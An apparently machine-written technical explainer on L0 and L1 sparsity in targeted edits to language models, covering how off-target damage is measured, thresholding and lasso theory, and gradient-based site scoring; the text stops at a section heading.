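# L0 and L1 Sparsity in Targeted Model Edits, and What They Preserve

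## What a sparse edit is and how off-target damage is measured

A targeted edit is a change to a trained neural network meant to alter one behaviour and leave the others as they were. Developers edit models to correct an outdated fact, to stop a chatbot producing abuse, or to remove knowledge they consider dangerous, because retraining a large model from scratch is slow and expensive. Many editing methods keep the change *sparse* by limiting either the number of places it touches (an L0 constraint) or the summed size of the changes (an L1 constraint). The reasoning is that a smaller edit should do less damage to other behaviours. Testing this requires a clear definition of an edit and a way to measure the damage, and measuring the damage is harder than it looks.

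### The parts of a model

Most of the models discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its *weights* are the stored numbers, up to many billions of them, that stay fixed once training ends. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes from those weights for a particular input, so they change from one input to the next.

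The model is a stack of layers, each containing *attention heads* and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP). An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP then transforms each token position separately, and the intermediate values inside it are its *neurons*. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total called the *residual stream*, which feeds all later layers. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. *Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) represents these heads and MLPs, along with the input and output, as a graph of 158 nodes with 11,611 connections, and looks for a handful of connections to cut.

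Training lowers a *loss*, a number that is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. The *gradient* lists how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts in the direction that lowers the loss. Most editing methods use the same procedure with a different loss.

### An edit as a vector

The original weights form one long list, θ₀. An edit is a second list, δ, of the same length, and the edited model has weights θ₀ + δ. For example, setting a weight of 0.3 to zero means an entry of −0.3 in δ. The edit's *support* is the set of positions where δ is not zero.

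Edits to activations fit the same description, except that the addition happens while the model runs and the stored weights don't change. In *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, Zhang (2026) gives each candidate edit a site in the model, a direction in which to push the activation there, and a coefficient that sets the strength of the push. The support is the set of candidates with non-zero coefficients. A common special case is *ablation*, which switches off a part of the model. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of methods for studying the insides of networks, distinguishes zero ablation, which sets the part's value to zero, from mean ablation, which sets it to its average over training data.

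A very sparse edit can still be very large. Ablating one component counts as one change, but the size of that change is whatever the component would otherwise have contributed. Zhang therefore sets separate limits on the number of active candidates and on the "energy", which is the average squared size of the push.

### Three things people call sparse

The word "sparse" can describe an edit, a model's weights, or its activations. A model can have any one of these kinds of sparsity without the others.

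Pruning half the weights of a 7-billion-weight model to save memory leaves the model sparse, but the edit itself is very dense, with 3.5 billion non-zero entries. Zeroing 1,000 chosen weights in the same model is an extremely sparse edit, and it leaves the model about as dense as before.

Activations are sparse when few units are active on a given input. A *sparse autoencoder*, for instance, is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active "features" out of many thousands. Changing one feature is an edit with a support of one when counted in features. In the model's own activations, the same edit is usually dense, because the feature corresponds to a direction with some component along nearly every coordinate. How rarely the feature is active affects how often the edit does anything, not how many coordinates it changes.

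Confusing sparse weights with sparse edits leads people to rely on the wrong evidence. For example, a network's ability to survive losing half its weights doesn't show that a small edit is safe. The two can even require opposite training penalties. Li and colleagues use tools from the pruning literature to learn a mask, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that sets which connections to keep. Pruning rewards zeros in such a mask, but Li and colleagues penalise them because they want as few ablations as possible.

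### Editing as a constrained problem

What an editor wants is easy to write down. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, state it as a constrained optimisation, which in the notation used here is

minimise L_target(θ₀ + δ), subject to L_pres(θ₀ + δ) − L_pres(θ₀) ≤ ε.

L_target is low when the target behaviour has changed as intended. L_pres is the loss on a *preservation set*, a set of examples that represent everything that must not change, and ε is the amount of harm the editor will tolerate. (Their version allows other measures of distance between the two losses.) Many methods replace the hard limit with a penalty and minimise L_target + λ·L_pres, where λ sets the weight given to preservation relative to the target change. A penalty is convenient, but on its own it doesn't guarantee any particular level of preservation. Ikram and colleagues add that tuning it can take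 a lot of computation when the preservation set is far larger than the set of edits.

This statement does not require δ to be sparse. Sparse methods add that requirement, which constrains the form of the edit, whereas ε constrains its effects. Neither constraint mathematically implies the other, because an edit with a single non-zero entry can exceed the tolerance and one with billions can stay within it. If sparse edits do preserve other abilities, it is because of how trained networks happen to work.

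The preservation set is also only a sample, and it can contain the behaviour the editor wants to remove. Li and colleagues point out that ordinary web text includes some toxic text, so an objective that protects performance on web text while damaging it on toxic text partly conflicts with itself.

### What "surgical" would have to mean

Papers often describe a successful edit as surgical, which is best treated as two testable claims. An edit has *efficacy* if it changed the target behaviour and *specificity* if it left other behaviours unchanged. Both are needed, because an edit that changes no weights has perfect specificity.

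Li and colleagues call an edit specific only if it does not raise the loss on any behaviour that shares no inputs with the target, where a behaviour is a distribution of inputs on which the model has low loss. Nobody can test every such behaviour, so in practice the evidence for specificity is limited to the off-target behaviours that were tested. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, instead define it as similarity between the model's behaviour before and after the edit, regardless of whether its answers are correct, so an accidental improvement on an unrelated task also counts against the edit. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, similarly distinguish *capability* metrics, which measure how good a model is, from *distance* metrics, which measure how much it differs from another model.

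### The measures and their blind spots

**Benchmark accuracy**, the usual capability metric, compares the edited model's score on a standard set of questions with the original's. It can miss changes because gains and losses cancel. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models stayed within about 2 points of the original's accuracy in most cases, while up to 13.6% of answers had flipped between right and wrong. Gains nearly offset losses even though a model that is mostly right has more to lose than to gain. The researchers attribute this to models tending to choose wrong answers by a smaller margin than right ones, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily, and some of them become correct.

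Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. Across 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its baseline on one task, the typical share of questions whose correctness changed was about five times the typical change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Compression disturbs the whole model, so the ratio may well be different for a small edit, but newly correct and newly wrong answers can cancel out in either case.

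**Perplexity** on ordinary text is the exponential of the average loss per token, and roughly measures how poorly the model predicts normal writing. It can cover a lot of text with little compute, but it has the same weakness because it is also an average. Dutta and colleagues note that adding symmetric noise of any size to the log-probabilities leaves perplexity unchanged. A model can also lose a narrow skill that takes up a tiny fraction of the text without much change in perplexity.

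**KL divergence** avoids the cancellation by comparing the two models' whole output distributions at each token. For original probabilities p and edited probabilities q,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) ),

where the sum runs over possible next tokens v. Suppose the original model gives two tokens 0.7 and 0.3, and the edited one gives them 0.5 each. Then KL = 0.7·ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3·ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.236 − 0.153, or about 0.08 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). It is zero only if nothing moved. The order matters too: with p and q swapped, the answer is about 0.09.

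KL values are harder to relate to changes in the generated text. A shift from 0.51/0.49 to 0.49/0.51 has a KL of less than 0.001 nats but changes the model's first choice, while a shift from 0.9/0.1 to 0.6/0.4 has a KL of about 0.23 nats and leaves the first choice the same. Averaging over tokens hides further differences, since 0.08 nats on each of a hundred tokens gives the same mean as 8 nats on one token and none on the rest. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested 19 models on five collections of text and found that the number of changed first choices per unit of √KL varied fourfold across combinations of model and text. KL is therefore a reasonable way to rank edits of one model on one set of prompts, but it is poorly suited to comparing figures from different papers. Total variation (half the summed absolute change in the probabilities,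 or 0.3 for the shift from 0.9/0.1 to 0.6/0.4) tracked changed choices much more closely, at a median ratio of 1.05, but reports seldom give it.

All three measures depend on the choice of prompts, and randomly chosen prompts are mostly far from the target. **Tests on closely related behaviours** cover the cases where damage is most likely. In their work on removing toxic output, Li and colleagues checked whether the model could still continue ordinary text after a toxic passage. In their comparison, a conventionally fine-tuned model did badly on this test, although it looked unharmed on ordinary text alone. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly tests other contexts that call for the tokens the edit suppressed, along with standard benchmarks and KL on random contexts.

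The choice of neighbouring test strongly affects what damage is detected. A common test in fact editing checks whether the edited model still prefers a neighbouring fact's old answer to the newly inserted one. If the edit moved Watts Humphrey's workplace from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the test checks whether the model still prefers Illinois for Mike, who also works there. Liu and colleagues object that this catches only one kind of error, because the model can change a lot without ever preferring Massachusetts for Mike. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) had already reported that CounterFact, a standard benchmark of this kind, failed to detect the low specificity of two leading fact-editing methods. The paper proposed a harder version of the benchmark and a KL measure on neighbouring prompts.

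Scoring against a fixed correct answer leaves very little room to detect damage when the unedited model already scores close to zero. Liu and colleagues ran an unedited Llama 3 model on 2,000 questions from a dataset widely used to measure specificity. The model's answer agreed with the official one on only about 33% of them, and even among those, it reproduced the exact expected wording about 0.5% of the time.

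The last distinction is between **free generation** and scoring with the correct text supplied. Under *teacher forcing*, the tester feeds the model the correct answer token by token and checks each prediction, so an early mistake doesn't affect later ones. After "Massachusetts", almost any model will predict "Institute of Technology", whatever the question was. On questions where Llama 3's answer disagreed with the official one, it still predicted 37.6% of tokens correctly under teacher forcing. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that edits with around 96% success under the usual teacher-forced tests averaged 38.5% when the models had to write their own answers and decide where to stop. That gap concerns efficacy, and their single edits did little damage to unrelated facts. But teacher forcing can also inflate scores on off-target tests, because a model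 that has started to repeat itself or produce nonsense may still predict the next token of a supplied text quite well.

### How much "no change" a test can support

Even a well-chosen test has sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats benchmark questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. With accuracy a on n independent questions, the standard error is √(a(1−a)/n). For 80% accuracy on 500 questions, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. Comparing two such scores as if they came from separate sets of questions gives a standard error of 2.5 points for the difference, so the comparison might well fail to detect a 4-point drop in accuracy caused by an edit.

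However, the edited and original models answer the same questions, so we can compare them question by question. Most questions then add no noise, because both models get them right or both get them wrong. If the edit changes correctness on 25 of the 500 questions, with losses and gains about equal, the standard error of the difference falls to √(0.05/500), or 1 point. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, adds that when answers are sampled at random, scores also vary from one run to the next, and that averaging several answers per question reduces this part of the noise. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, he puts the smallest reliably detectable difference between typical models at 11 points without question-by-question comparison or averaging, and 2 to 4 points with both.

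Questions often come in groups, such as several about one passage, and error bars that don't account for this can be too narrow. Miller found that accounting for it could triple the standard error. As a simple safeguard, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) first compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent effect is noise.

Singh argues that a tester who claims no damage has to set a margin in advance and show that the difference in accuracy lies within it. Failing to find damage is not enough. His formula for planning the number of questions is n = (2.49·√p / m)², where p is the share of questions whose correctness changes and m is the margin. This many questions gives an 80% chance of showing that the difference is within the margin when the true difference is zero. If p is 5%, a 2-point margin takes about 770 questions and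 a 1-point margin about 3,100. Singh audited 16 published claims of equivalence, all about compressed models, and none had declared a margin.

### Size-matched random controls

A sparse edit may pass all these tests because the method chose the right places, or because almost any edit that small would have done no harm. To tell which, one can run the same tests on a *size-matched random control*, an edit of the same size and form made somewhere else or with its content scrambled.

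The same logic applies when an edit does cause damage. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, ablated blocks of image-recognition models and compared each ablation with a shuffled copy of the same disturbance, equal in size and applied at the same point. In one family of models, the shuffled copy did nearly as much harm, so most of the damage came from disturbing the model at that point rather than from losing what the block had computed.

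A random control needs to match the targeted edit in more than the number of weights, since the targeted weights may be unusually large or concentrated in one part of the model. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) sorts the weights of each matrix into ten bins by magnitude, then draws random weights from the same matrices and bins as its 1,000 targeted ones. For sparse autoencoder features, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) matches the total size of what the ablation removes, because two sets with the same number of features can differ greatly in how much they contribute. A single random draw can also give an unusual result by chance, and *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) uses twenty draws for each type of control.

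If random edits of the same size change a benchmark score as little as the targeted edit does, the stable score is not evidence that the method's choice of location helped. If the random edits do more harm, the choice of location did protect something. Because the random edits are as sparse as the targeted one, this comparison can't show whether sparsity helped. Testing that requires a denser edit with the same effect on the target.

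## What the L0 and L1 penalties each measure

L0 and L1 are two ways to put a number on how much an edit changes. For an edit δ with n entries,

‖δ‖₀ = the number of entries with δᵢ ≠ 0

‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|.

The edit (3, 0, −0.1) has an L0 count of 2 and an L1 norm of 3.1. Penalising the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, limits an edit's size without making it sparse. Editors usually penalise the sum of squares itself, which is 9.01 here.

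Doubling a vector must double its norm, but doubling δ leaves the L0 count unchanged, so L0 is not a true norm. *Cardinality Minimization, Constraints, and Regularization* (Tillmann, Bienstock and colleagues, 2021) calls it the "so-called" ℓ0-norm.

### Why the count is hard to minimise

The L0 penalty is hard to train with gradients because each entry contributes 0 if it is zero and 1 otherwise. The penalty is therefore flat except where an entry changes to or from zero, and its gradient gives no information about which entries to drop. Searching through every possible support, or set of nonzero entries, is also impractical, since n parameters have 2ⁿ of them, as Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) point out in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*. Finding the best five connections to cut among the 11,611 in Li and colleagues' graph of GPT-2 Small would mean comparing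 about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ sets.

In regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of predictors, this problem is known as *best subset selection*, the search for the k predictors that give the best fit. Natarajan showed in 1995 that it is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues (2019) adapted his construction in *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems* to the version that penalises the number of predictors instead of capping it.

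NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and some problems can be solved in a reasonable time. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, describe a run in which a commercial solver found the best 8 of 100 predictors in about 3 minutes. Brute force would have compared about 186 billion subsets. Most problems of that size took the solver an hour or more, and a language model has far more than 100 weights.

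The L1 norm is much easier to work with than L0 because it is *convex*, meaning that between any two edits it never rises above the straight line joining their values. Adding it to a convex loss gives another convex problem, so every local minimum is also global. For a regression with 500 observations and 100 predictors, Hastie and colleagues computed the L1 solutions for 100 different penalty weights in under 0.01 seconds. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so adding an L1 penalty doesn't guarantee that editors will find a global minimum, though it does give them a slope that gradient methods can use.

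That slope also explains why L1 produces exact zeros. Suppose that moving an entry slightly away from zero lowers the loss at a rate g. An L1 penalty with weight λ has slope λ even for the smallest move, so if |g| is no more than λ, the entry stays at exactly zero. A squared penalty λδ² has slope 2λδ, which is zero at δ = 0, so any entry that can lower the loss even slightly will move. L2 edits therefore tend to have many small entries and hardly any that are exactly zero.

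*Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) introduced L1-constrained regression as the *lasso* and gave a geometric version of this argument. With two entries, the solutions allowed by |δ₁| + |δ₂| ≤ t form a diamond with corners on the axes. The best allowed solution is often at a corner, where one entry is zero. The corresponding region for L2 is a disc, which has no corners.

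### Hard and soft thresholding

The difference between the penalties is easiest to see when each entry can be chosen separately. Let z be the edit someone would make with no penalty at all, and choose δ to minimise

½ Σ (zᵢ − δᵢ)² + penalty(δ).

For an L1 penalty λ|δ|, the derivative at positive δ is δ − z + λ, which is zero at δ = z − λ. This solution is only positive if z is greater than λ. Negative values work the same way with the signs reversed, and when |z| ≤ λ the minimum is at zero. The result is *soft thresholding*:

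δ = sign(z) · max(|z| − λ, 0).

An L0 penalty costs λ for any non-zero entry, whatever its size. If the entry is going to be non-zero, it may as well equal z, for a total cost of λ. Setting it to zero costs ½z². The entry is therefore worth keeping only if ½z² > λ, which gives *hard thresholding*:

δ = z if |z| > √(2λ), and 0 otherwise.

A squared penalty (λ/2)δ² gives δ = z/(1 + λ), which scales every entry down by the same factor. For z = (3, 1, 0.4), the three rules give:

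| Penalty | Edit | L0 count | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.5 | (2.5, 0.5, 0) | 2 | 3.0 |
| L0, λ = 0.4 | (3, 1, 0) | 2 | 4.0 |
| Squared L2, λ = 0.5 | (2, 0.67, 0.27) | 3 | 2.93 |

The L0 cut-off here is √0.8, or about 0.89. Dropping the 0.4 adds 0.08 to the distance term and removes a penalty of 0.4. Dropping the 1 would add 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 penalty it would remove, so the 1 stays.

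In *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and its Oracle Properties*, Fan and Li (2001) derive both thresholding rules for regressions whose predictors are uncorrelated and have unit length. They argue that a good penalty should leave large entries nearly unchanged, set small ones to zero, and respond continuously to changes in z. Hard thresholding isn't continuous. With a cut-off of 0.89, an entry of 0.88 becomes 0 while an entry of 0.90 stays at 0.90, so building the edit from slightly different prompts could switch a site from untouched to fully edited. Soft thresholding is continuous but shrinks large entries.

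Fan and Li propose a penalty called SCAD that satisfies all three requirements. It treats small entries as L1 does, subtracts less from larger ones, and leaves the largest unchanged. With λ = 0.5 and their suggested value for its other parameter, (3, 1, 0.4) becomes (3, 0.5, 0). The drawback is that SCAD is not convex.

### Shrinkage bias

Soft thresholding shrank each entry it kept by 0.5, which is a sixth of the 3 and half of the 1. This effect is called *shrinkage bias*. In an edit, L1 can therefore select good sites but change them too little, leaving some of the target behaviour in place.

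Tibshirani's example with prostate cancer data shows the same thing in regression. The lasso and best subset selection chose the same three of eight clinical measures. Best subset selection tended to give larger coefficients than a fit using all eight measures, and the lasso gave smaller ones.

Shrinkage also makes experiments on preservation harder to interpret. Raising the L1 penalty generally makes an edit both sparser and weaker, and a weaker edit would normally do less off-target damage however many sites it touched. If off-target performance improves as the penalty rises, an experimenter can't attribute the improvement to sparsity without checking that the target behaviour still changed by the same amount.

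One remedy is to use L1 only to choose the sites, then fit the strengths again at those sites without the penalty. The *relaxed lasso* that Hastie and colleagues tested mixes the two fits:

γ · (L1 solution) + (1 − γ) · (unpenalised fit on the same support).

In the example above, γ = 1 gives the L1 answer (2.5, 0.5, 0), γ = 0.5 gives (2.75, 0.75, 0), and γ = 0 removes all shrinkage and gives (3, 1, 0).

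### An example where the penalties choose different sites

So far, L0 and L1 have selected the same entries and differed only in size. They can also select different entries when the effects of sites overlap. Suppose an edit has to raise two target quantities by exactly 1 each, and three sites are available. One unit of change at site A raises only the first target, by 1. One unit at site B raises only the second, also by 1. One unit at site C raises both by 0.4. The edit must satisfy

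δ_A + 0.4 δ_C = 1 and δ_B + 0.4 δ_C = 1.

Choosing δ_C fixes both of the other strengths at 1 − 0.4 δ_C. For δ_C between 0 and 2.5, the L1 norm is 2(1 − 0.4 δ_C) + δ_C = 2 + 0.2 δ_C, which is smallest when site C isn't used. The sum of squares is smallest at δ_C ≈ 0.61.

| What is minimised | Edit (A, B, C) | L0 count | L1 norm | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | (0, 0, 2.5) | 1 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
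| L1 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| L2 | (0.76, 0.76, 0.61) | 3 | 2.12 | 1.52 |

All three edits produce exactly the requested change on both targets. The edit with the fewest nonzero entries has the largest L1 norm and by far the largest sum of squares.

The L0 penalty does not limit how strongly an edit pushes at a site. If one unit of strength at site C raised each target by only 0.01, the L0 solution would still use that site alone, at a strength of 100. In a real network, a push that large could easily take the activations far outside their normal range, where effects measured with small pushes may no longer hold.

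The L1 norm doesn't determine how many entries are nonzero, since one entry of 2 and 200 entries of 0.01 have the same L1 norm. Zhang's separate limits on the number of active candidates and the energy of the push, described earlier, are a way to control both the number and the size of the changes.

### Units and parts

The L1 result also depends on the units. Suppose we redefine a unit at site C as twice the original push. One unit now raises each target by 0.8, so site C alone can make the full edit at a strength of 1.25. That is below the total of 2 for sites A and B, so the L1 solution switches to site C, even though the network and the available edits are unchanged. The L0 solution uses site C with either unit.

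Tibshirani avoids this problem in regression by standardising the predictors first. Network weights have no such natural scale. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. After this rescaling, an edit that zeroes the incoming weights has ten times the L1 norm but the same L0 count and the same effect on the model.

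The L0 count depends on what the editor treats as one part, so two counts are comparable only if they use the same kind of part. For example, switching off an attention head in GPT-2 Small by zeroing its 64 × 768 output matrix is one change counted in heads and 49,152 changes counted in weights. When Louizos and colleagues switch whole groups of weights on or off together, they multiply the penalty for each group by the number of weights in it. Otherwise, editing a large group would add the same penalty as editing a small one.

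### Penalties and budgets

Editors can limit either measure with a penalty weighted by λ or with a hard cap (a budget), just as they can with the preservation loss. Hastie and colleagues note that in the lasso, for each L1 budget, some λ gives the same solution. The editor has to find that λ, usually by trying several. This equivalence between budgets and penalties relies on a convex loss, so it may not hold exactly in a network.

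An L0 penalty and an L0 budget are not equivalent, even in simple regressions. Tillmann and colleagues give a small example with two entries. The lowest achievable loss is 1 if both entries are zero, 0.8 if one can be non-zero, and 0 if both can. With a penalty of λ per non-zero entry, the totals are 1, 0.8 + λ and 2λ. The one-entry solution beats the all-zero solution only if λ is below 0.2, and it beats the two-entry solution only if λ is above 0.8. No λ satisfies both conditions, so the penalty never gives the one-entry solution, but a budget of one entry does.

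*Homotopy based algorithms for ℓ0-regularized least-squares* (2014) formulates both versions as searches over supports. For a given support, the loss plus the penalty is a straight line in λ, with a slope equal to the number of entries. The penalty version picks the lowest line at each λ, so it skips any support size whose lines are never the lowest. This happens in the two-entry example because the second change reduces the loss more than the first. We might expect the same in a network where either of two components can produce the target behaviour alone, because cutting one changes little and cutting both removes the behaviour.

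A requirement such as "edit at most ten heads" is an L0 budget. With L1, the editor has to adjust λ or the L1 budget until at most ten heads remain, which also changes the strength of the edit.

### Masks between 0 and 1

Many editing methods learn a mask over the parts of the model. In the examples below, 0 leaves a part alone and 1 edits it fully, the reverse of Li and colleagues' convention. No entry is negative, so the mask's L1 norm is the sum of its entries. If every entry is 0 or 1, this sum equals the number of edited parts. Louizos and colleagues use this fact to write the L0 count as a sum of on/off gates.

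L0 and L1 differ when some mask entries are between 0 and 1. Four entries of 0.5 and two entries of 1 both sum to 2, but the first mask edits four parts and the second edits two. Since no entry exceeds 1, the sum can be less than the number of edited parts but never more.

Penalising the sum of the mask entries doesn't necessarily push each one to 0 or 1. Suppose the loss from one part is ½(1 − m)² and the penalty on its mask entry m is 0.3m. The minimum is at m = 0.7, so the part ends up 70% ablated, which is shrinkage bias again. Rounding the entry up to 1 gives a stronger edit than the optimised one, and off-target results for the original mask may not hold for the rounded version. Louizos and colleagues designed *hard concrete* gates, which make exact zeros and ones much more likely while still allowing gradient-based training.

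The sum of a mask also differs from the L1 norm of the edit it produces. Fully ablating a weight adds 1 to the sum of the mask, whether the weight is 0.001 or 5, but it adds the weight's absolute value to the L1 norm of the edit.

### When L1 finds the L0 answer

Since L0 is so hard to minimise, it would be convenient if L1 always led to the same sites. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when it does for linear regression. They assume that only some of the predictors have non-zero coefficients in the true model, and ask whether the lasso finds exactly those. (An edit has no true model to recover, so the nearest equivalent is the smallest set of sites that achieves the target.)

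Their *irrepresentable condition* concerns how well the relevant predictors can imitate each irrelevant one. Find the weighted combination of relevant predictors that best reproduces the irrelevant predictor, give each weight a plus or minus according to the sign of that relevant predictor's true coefficient, and add up the results. The total must lie between −1 and 1. In symbols,

|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| < 1,

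where C₁₁ contains the correlations among the relevant predictors, C₂₁ those between irrelevant and relevant ones, and β₁ the true coefficients. Zhao and Yu proved that, up to a technicality about the limit of exactly 1, the lasso selects the right predictors given enough data if and only if this condition holds.

In the example with three sites, the L0 answer is site C alone. Multiplying C's effects (0.4, 0.4) by 0.4/0.32 = 1.25 brings them closest to A's effects (1, 0). This multiplier is above 1, so the condition fails, and L1 chooses A and B. If we rescale the sites so that their effect vectors all have length 1, the multiplier drops to about 0.71 and L1 chooses C, so the disagreement came entirely from how the sites were scaled. Zhao and Yu show that after such rescaling, the condition always holds when the true model has a single predictor, provided no other predictor is perfectly correlated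 with it.

Rescaling doesn't solve the problem when the answer has several correlated parts. In one of Zhao and Yu's simulations, the outcome depends on two independent predictors, x₁ and x₂, with coefficients 2 and 3. A third predictor, x₃, has no effect of its own but equals ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ plus noise. All three have the same variance. The weights sum to 4/3, so the condition fails. The lasso selects x₃ first and never drops it, even with 1,000 observations. A coefficient of 1 on x₃ has roughly the same effect on the prediction as coefficients of ⅔ on both x₁ and x₂, but it adds 1 to the L1 norm instead of 4/3. When Zhao and Yu changed the coefficient of x₁ from 2 to −2, the signed weights cancelled out and the lasso could select the right pair.

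They trace these errors to shrinkage. L1 shrinks the coefficients of relevant predictors too much, so irrelevant predictors correlated with them enter the model to make up the difference.

A simpler condition is that no two predictors have a correlation larger than c/(2q − 1), where q is the number of relevant predictors and c is a constant below 1. This limit on what researchers call *coherence* guarantees the irrepresentable condition, but it is very strict. With five relevant predictors, every correlation has to be below 0.11, and with fifty, below about 0.01.

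The irrepresentable condition is weaker but still often fails. Zhao and Yu generated random correlation matrices and checked how many satisfied it. About 83% did with 4 relevant predictors out of 32, about 20% with 32 out of 256, and none of the 1,000 matrices with 128 out of 256. Meinshausen and Yu (2008), in *Lasso-Type Recovery of Sparse Representations for High-Dimensional Data*, describe the condition as easily violated. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) uses it to explain why the lasso tends to select many irrelevant predictors.

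Even then, L1 can help narrow down the candidates. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008), a review, concludes that the lasso is likely to select the relevant predictors along with some irrelevant ones, and suggests a second step to choose among them. According to *Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2012), dropping small coefficients and refitting the rest can often improve the selection while keeping predictions accurate, under conditions much weaker than the irrepresentable condition.

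Correlated sites are probably common in transformers, because several heads and MLPs may push a given token's probability in the same direction. The results above are for linear models, and a network's response to even a small edit is at best roughly linear. The set of sites an L1 edit changes is therefore weak evidence that no other sites would have worked, or that fewer would not have been enough.

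### Best subset selection and the lasso under noise

Even a perfect L0 solver would not always be the better choice, because the L0 and L1 penalties respond differently to noise. Estimates of what each site does are partly noise because they come from a limited set of prompts.

Bertsimas, King and Mazumder reported in 2016 that best subset selection consistently predicted better than the lasso in their simulations. Hastie and colleagues suspected that the simulated data were unusually clean, as measured by the *signal-to-noise ratio*, the variance of the predictable part of the outcome divided by the variance of the noise. Bertsimas and colleagues had used ratios between about 2 and 10. Even at a ratio of 2, a perfect model explains two thirds of the variance, which Hastie and colleagues consider rare in many practical applications. They repeated the comparison with ratios from 0.05 to 6.

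The lasso predicted better when the ratio was low, and best subset selection generally did better when it was high. In the setting presented in detail, with moderately correlated predictors, the crossover came at a ratio of about 1.22 with 100 observations and 5 relevant predictors out of 10, and at about 0.42 with 500 observations and 5 relevant predictors out of 100. With 1,000 predictors and at most 100 observations, best subset selection often failed to overtake the lasso at any ratio tested. Limited computing time may partly explain this, because the solver had only 3 minutes for each subset size and could rarely confirm that it had found the best subset.

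The lasso does better on noisy data because it shrinks the coefficients it selects. Best subset selection keeps its coefficients at full strength, including any it chose by chance. Searching through many subsets also gives it more opportunities to fit noise. Hastie and colleagues show this with *effective degrees of freedom*, a measure of how closely a method's predictions follow the particular data it was given. For the lasso, this equals the average number of predictors selected, but for best subset selection it can be far higher. By the same reasoning, an edit with only three non-zero entries, at sites chosen from thousands, could overfit its prompts badly.

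The relaxed lasso performed as well as or better than every other method in nearly all settings. It was about as sparse as best subset selection except on the noisiest data. The ordinary lasso kept many more predictors when tuned for accuracy, because its sparser solutions shrank the coefficients too much. An editor who tunes an L1 penalty only for its effect on the target might therefore end up with a much larger support than necessary.

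All of these comparisons score the methods on how well they predict new data. For an edit, the rough equivalent would be efficacy on new prompts. Hastie and colleagues note that the methods might have ranked differently if they had been scored on whether they found the right predictors.

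## How a sparse edit is computed

A large model has too many possible supports to search them all, so practical methods replace the L0 problem with an easier one. The methods that need the least compute estimate the effect of each part separately and keep the best k. Others add parts one at a time, solve directly for the smallest L1 change, or train a mask by gradient descent. These methods can pick different sites for the same target behaviour, and they fail in different ways.

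### Scoring weights and keeping the top k

Suppose an editor wants to remove a behaviour by setting some weights to zero. Zeroing the weight θᵢ is an edit of −θᵢ. If gᵢ is the gradient of L_target for that weight, the loss should change by about

score = −θᵢ · gᵢ.

A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 has a score of −0.1, so zeroing it should bring the model closer to the target. One gradient calculation gives the score of every weight, whereas testing the weights individually would take one run per weight. The editor then zeroes the k weights with the lowest scores. The main choices are k and the prompts used to compute the gradients. Some procedures also score the weights on preservation data and leave unchanged the ones that matter there, as in the pruning experiments covered later.

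The score is a linear estimate of how much the loss changes when θᵢ is set to 0, so it can be wrong when the loss is curved. For example, if the loss is ½(1 − θ)² and the weight is 1, the gradient and the score are both zero, but zeroing the weight raises the loss by 0.5. This is a particular problem for scores on preservation data, because training has already pushed that loss towards a minimum, and a weight can look safe to remove only because its gradient is close to zero.

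Scores taken one at a time also miss interactions. To second order, the change in loss from an edit δ is

Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Hᵢᵢδᵢ² + Σᵢ<ⱼ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ,

where Hᵢⱼ measures how much changing one weight alters the gradient of another. First-order scores contain only the first sum. Actually zeroing each weight in turn would add the second, but no list of individual scores contains the third.

Suppose two components work in a chain and the strength of the behaviour is a · b, with a = b = 1. Cutting either one removes the whole behaviour, so both get top scores and a top-2 rule cuts both. The second cut has no further effect on the behaviour and may harm something else. When two components are backups, so that either can produce the behaviour alone, both score near zero and the rule can leave both in place.

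### Adding one site at a time

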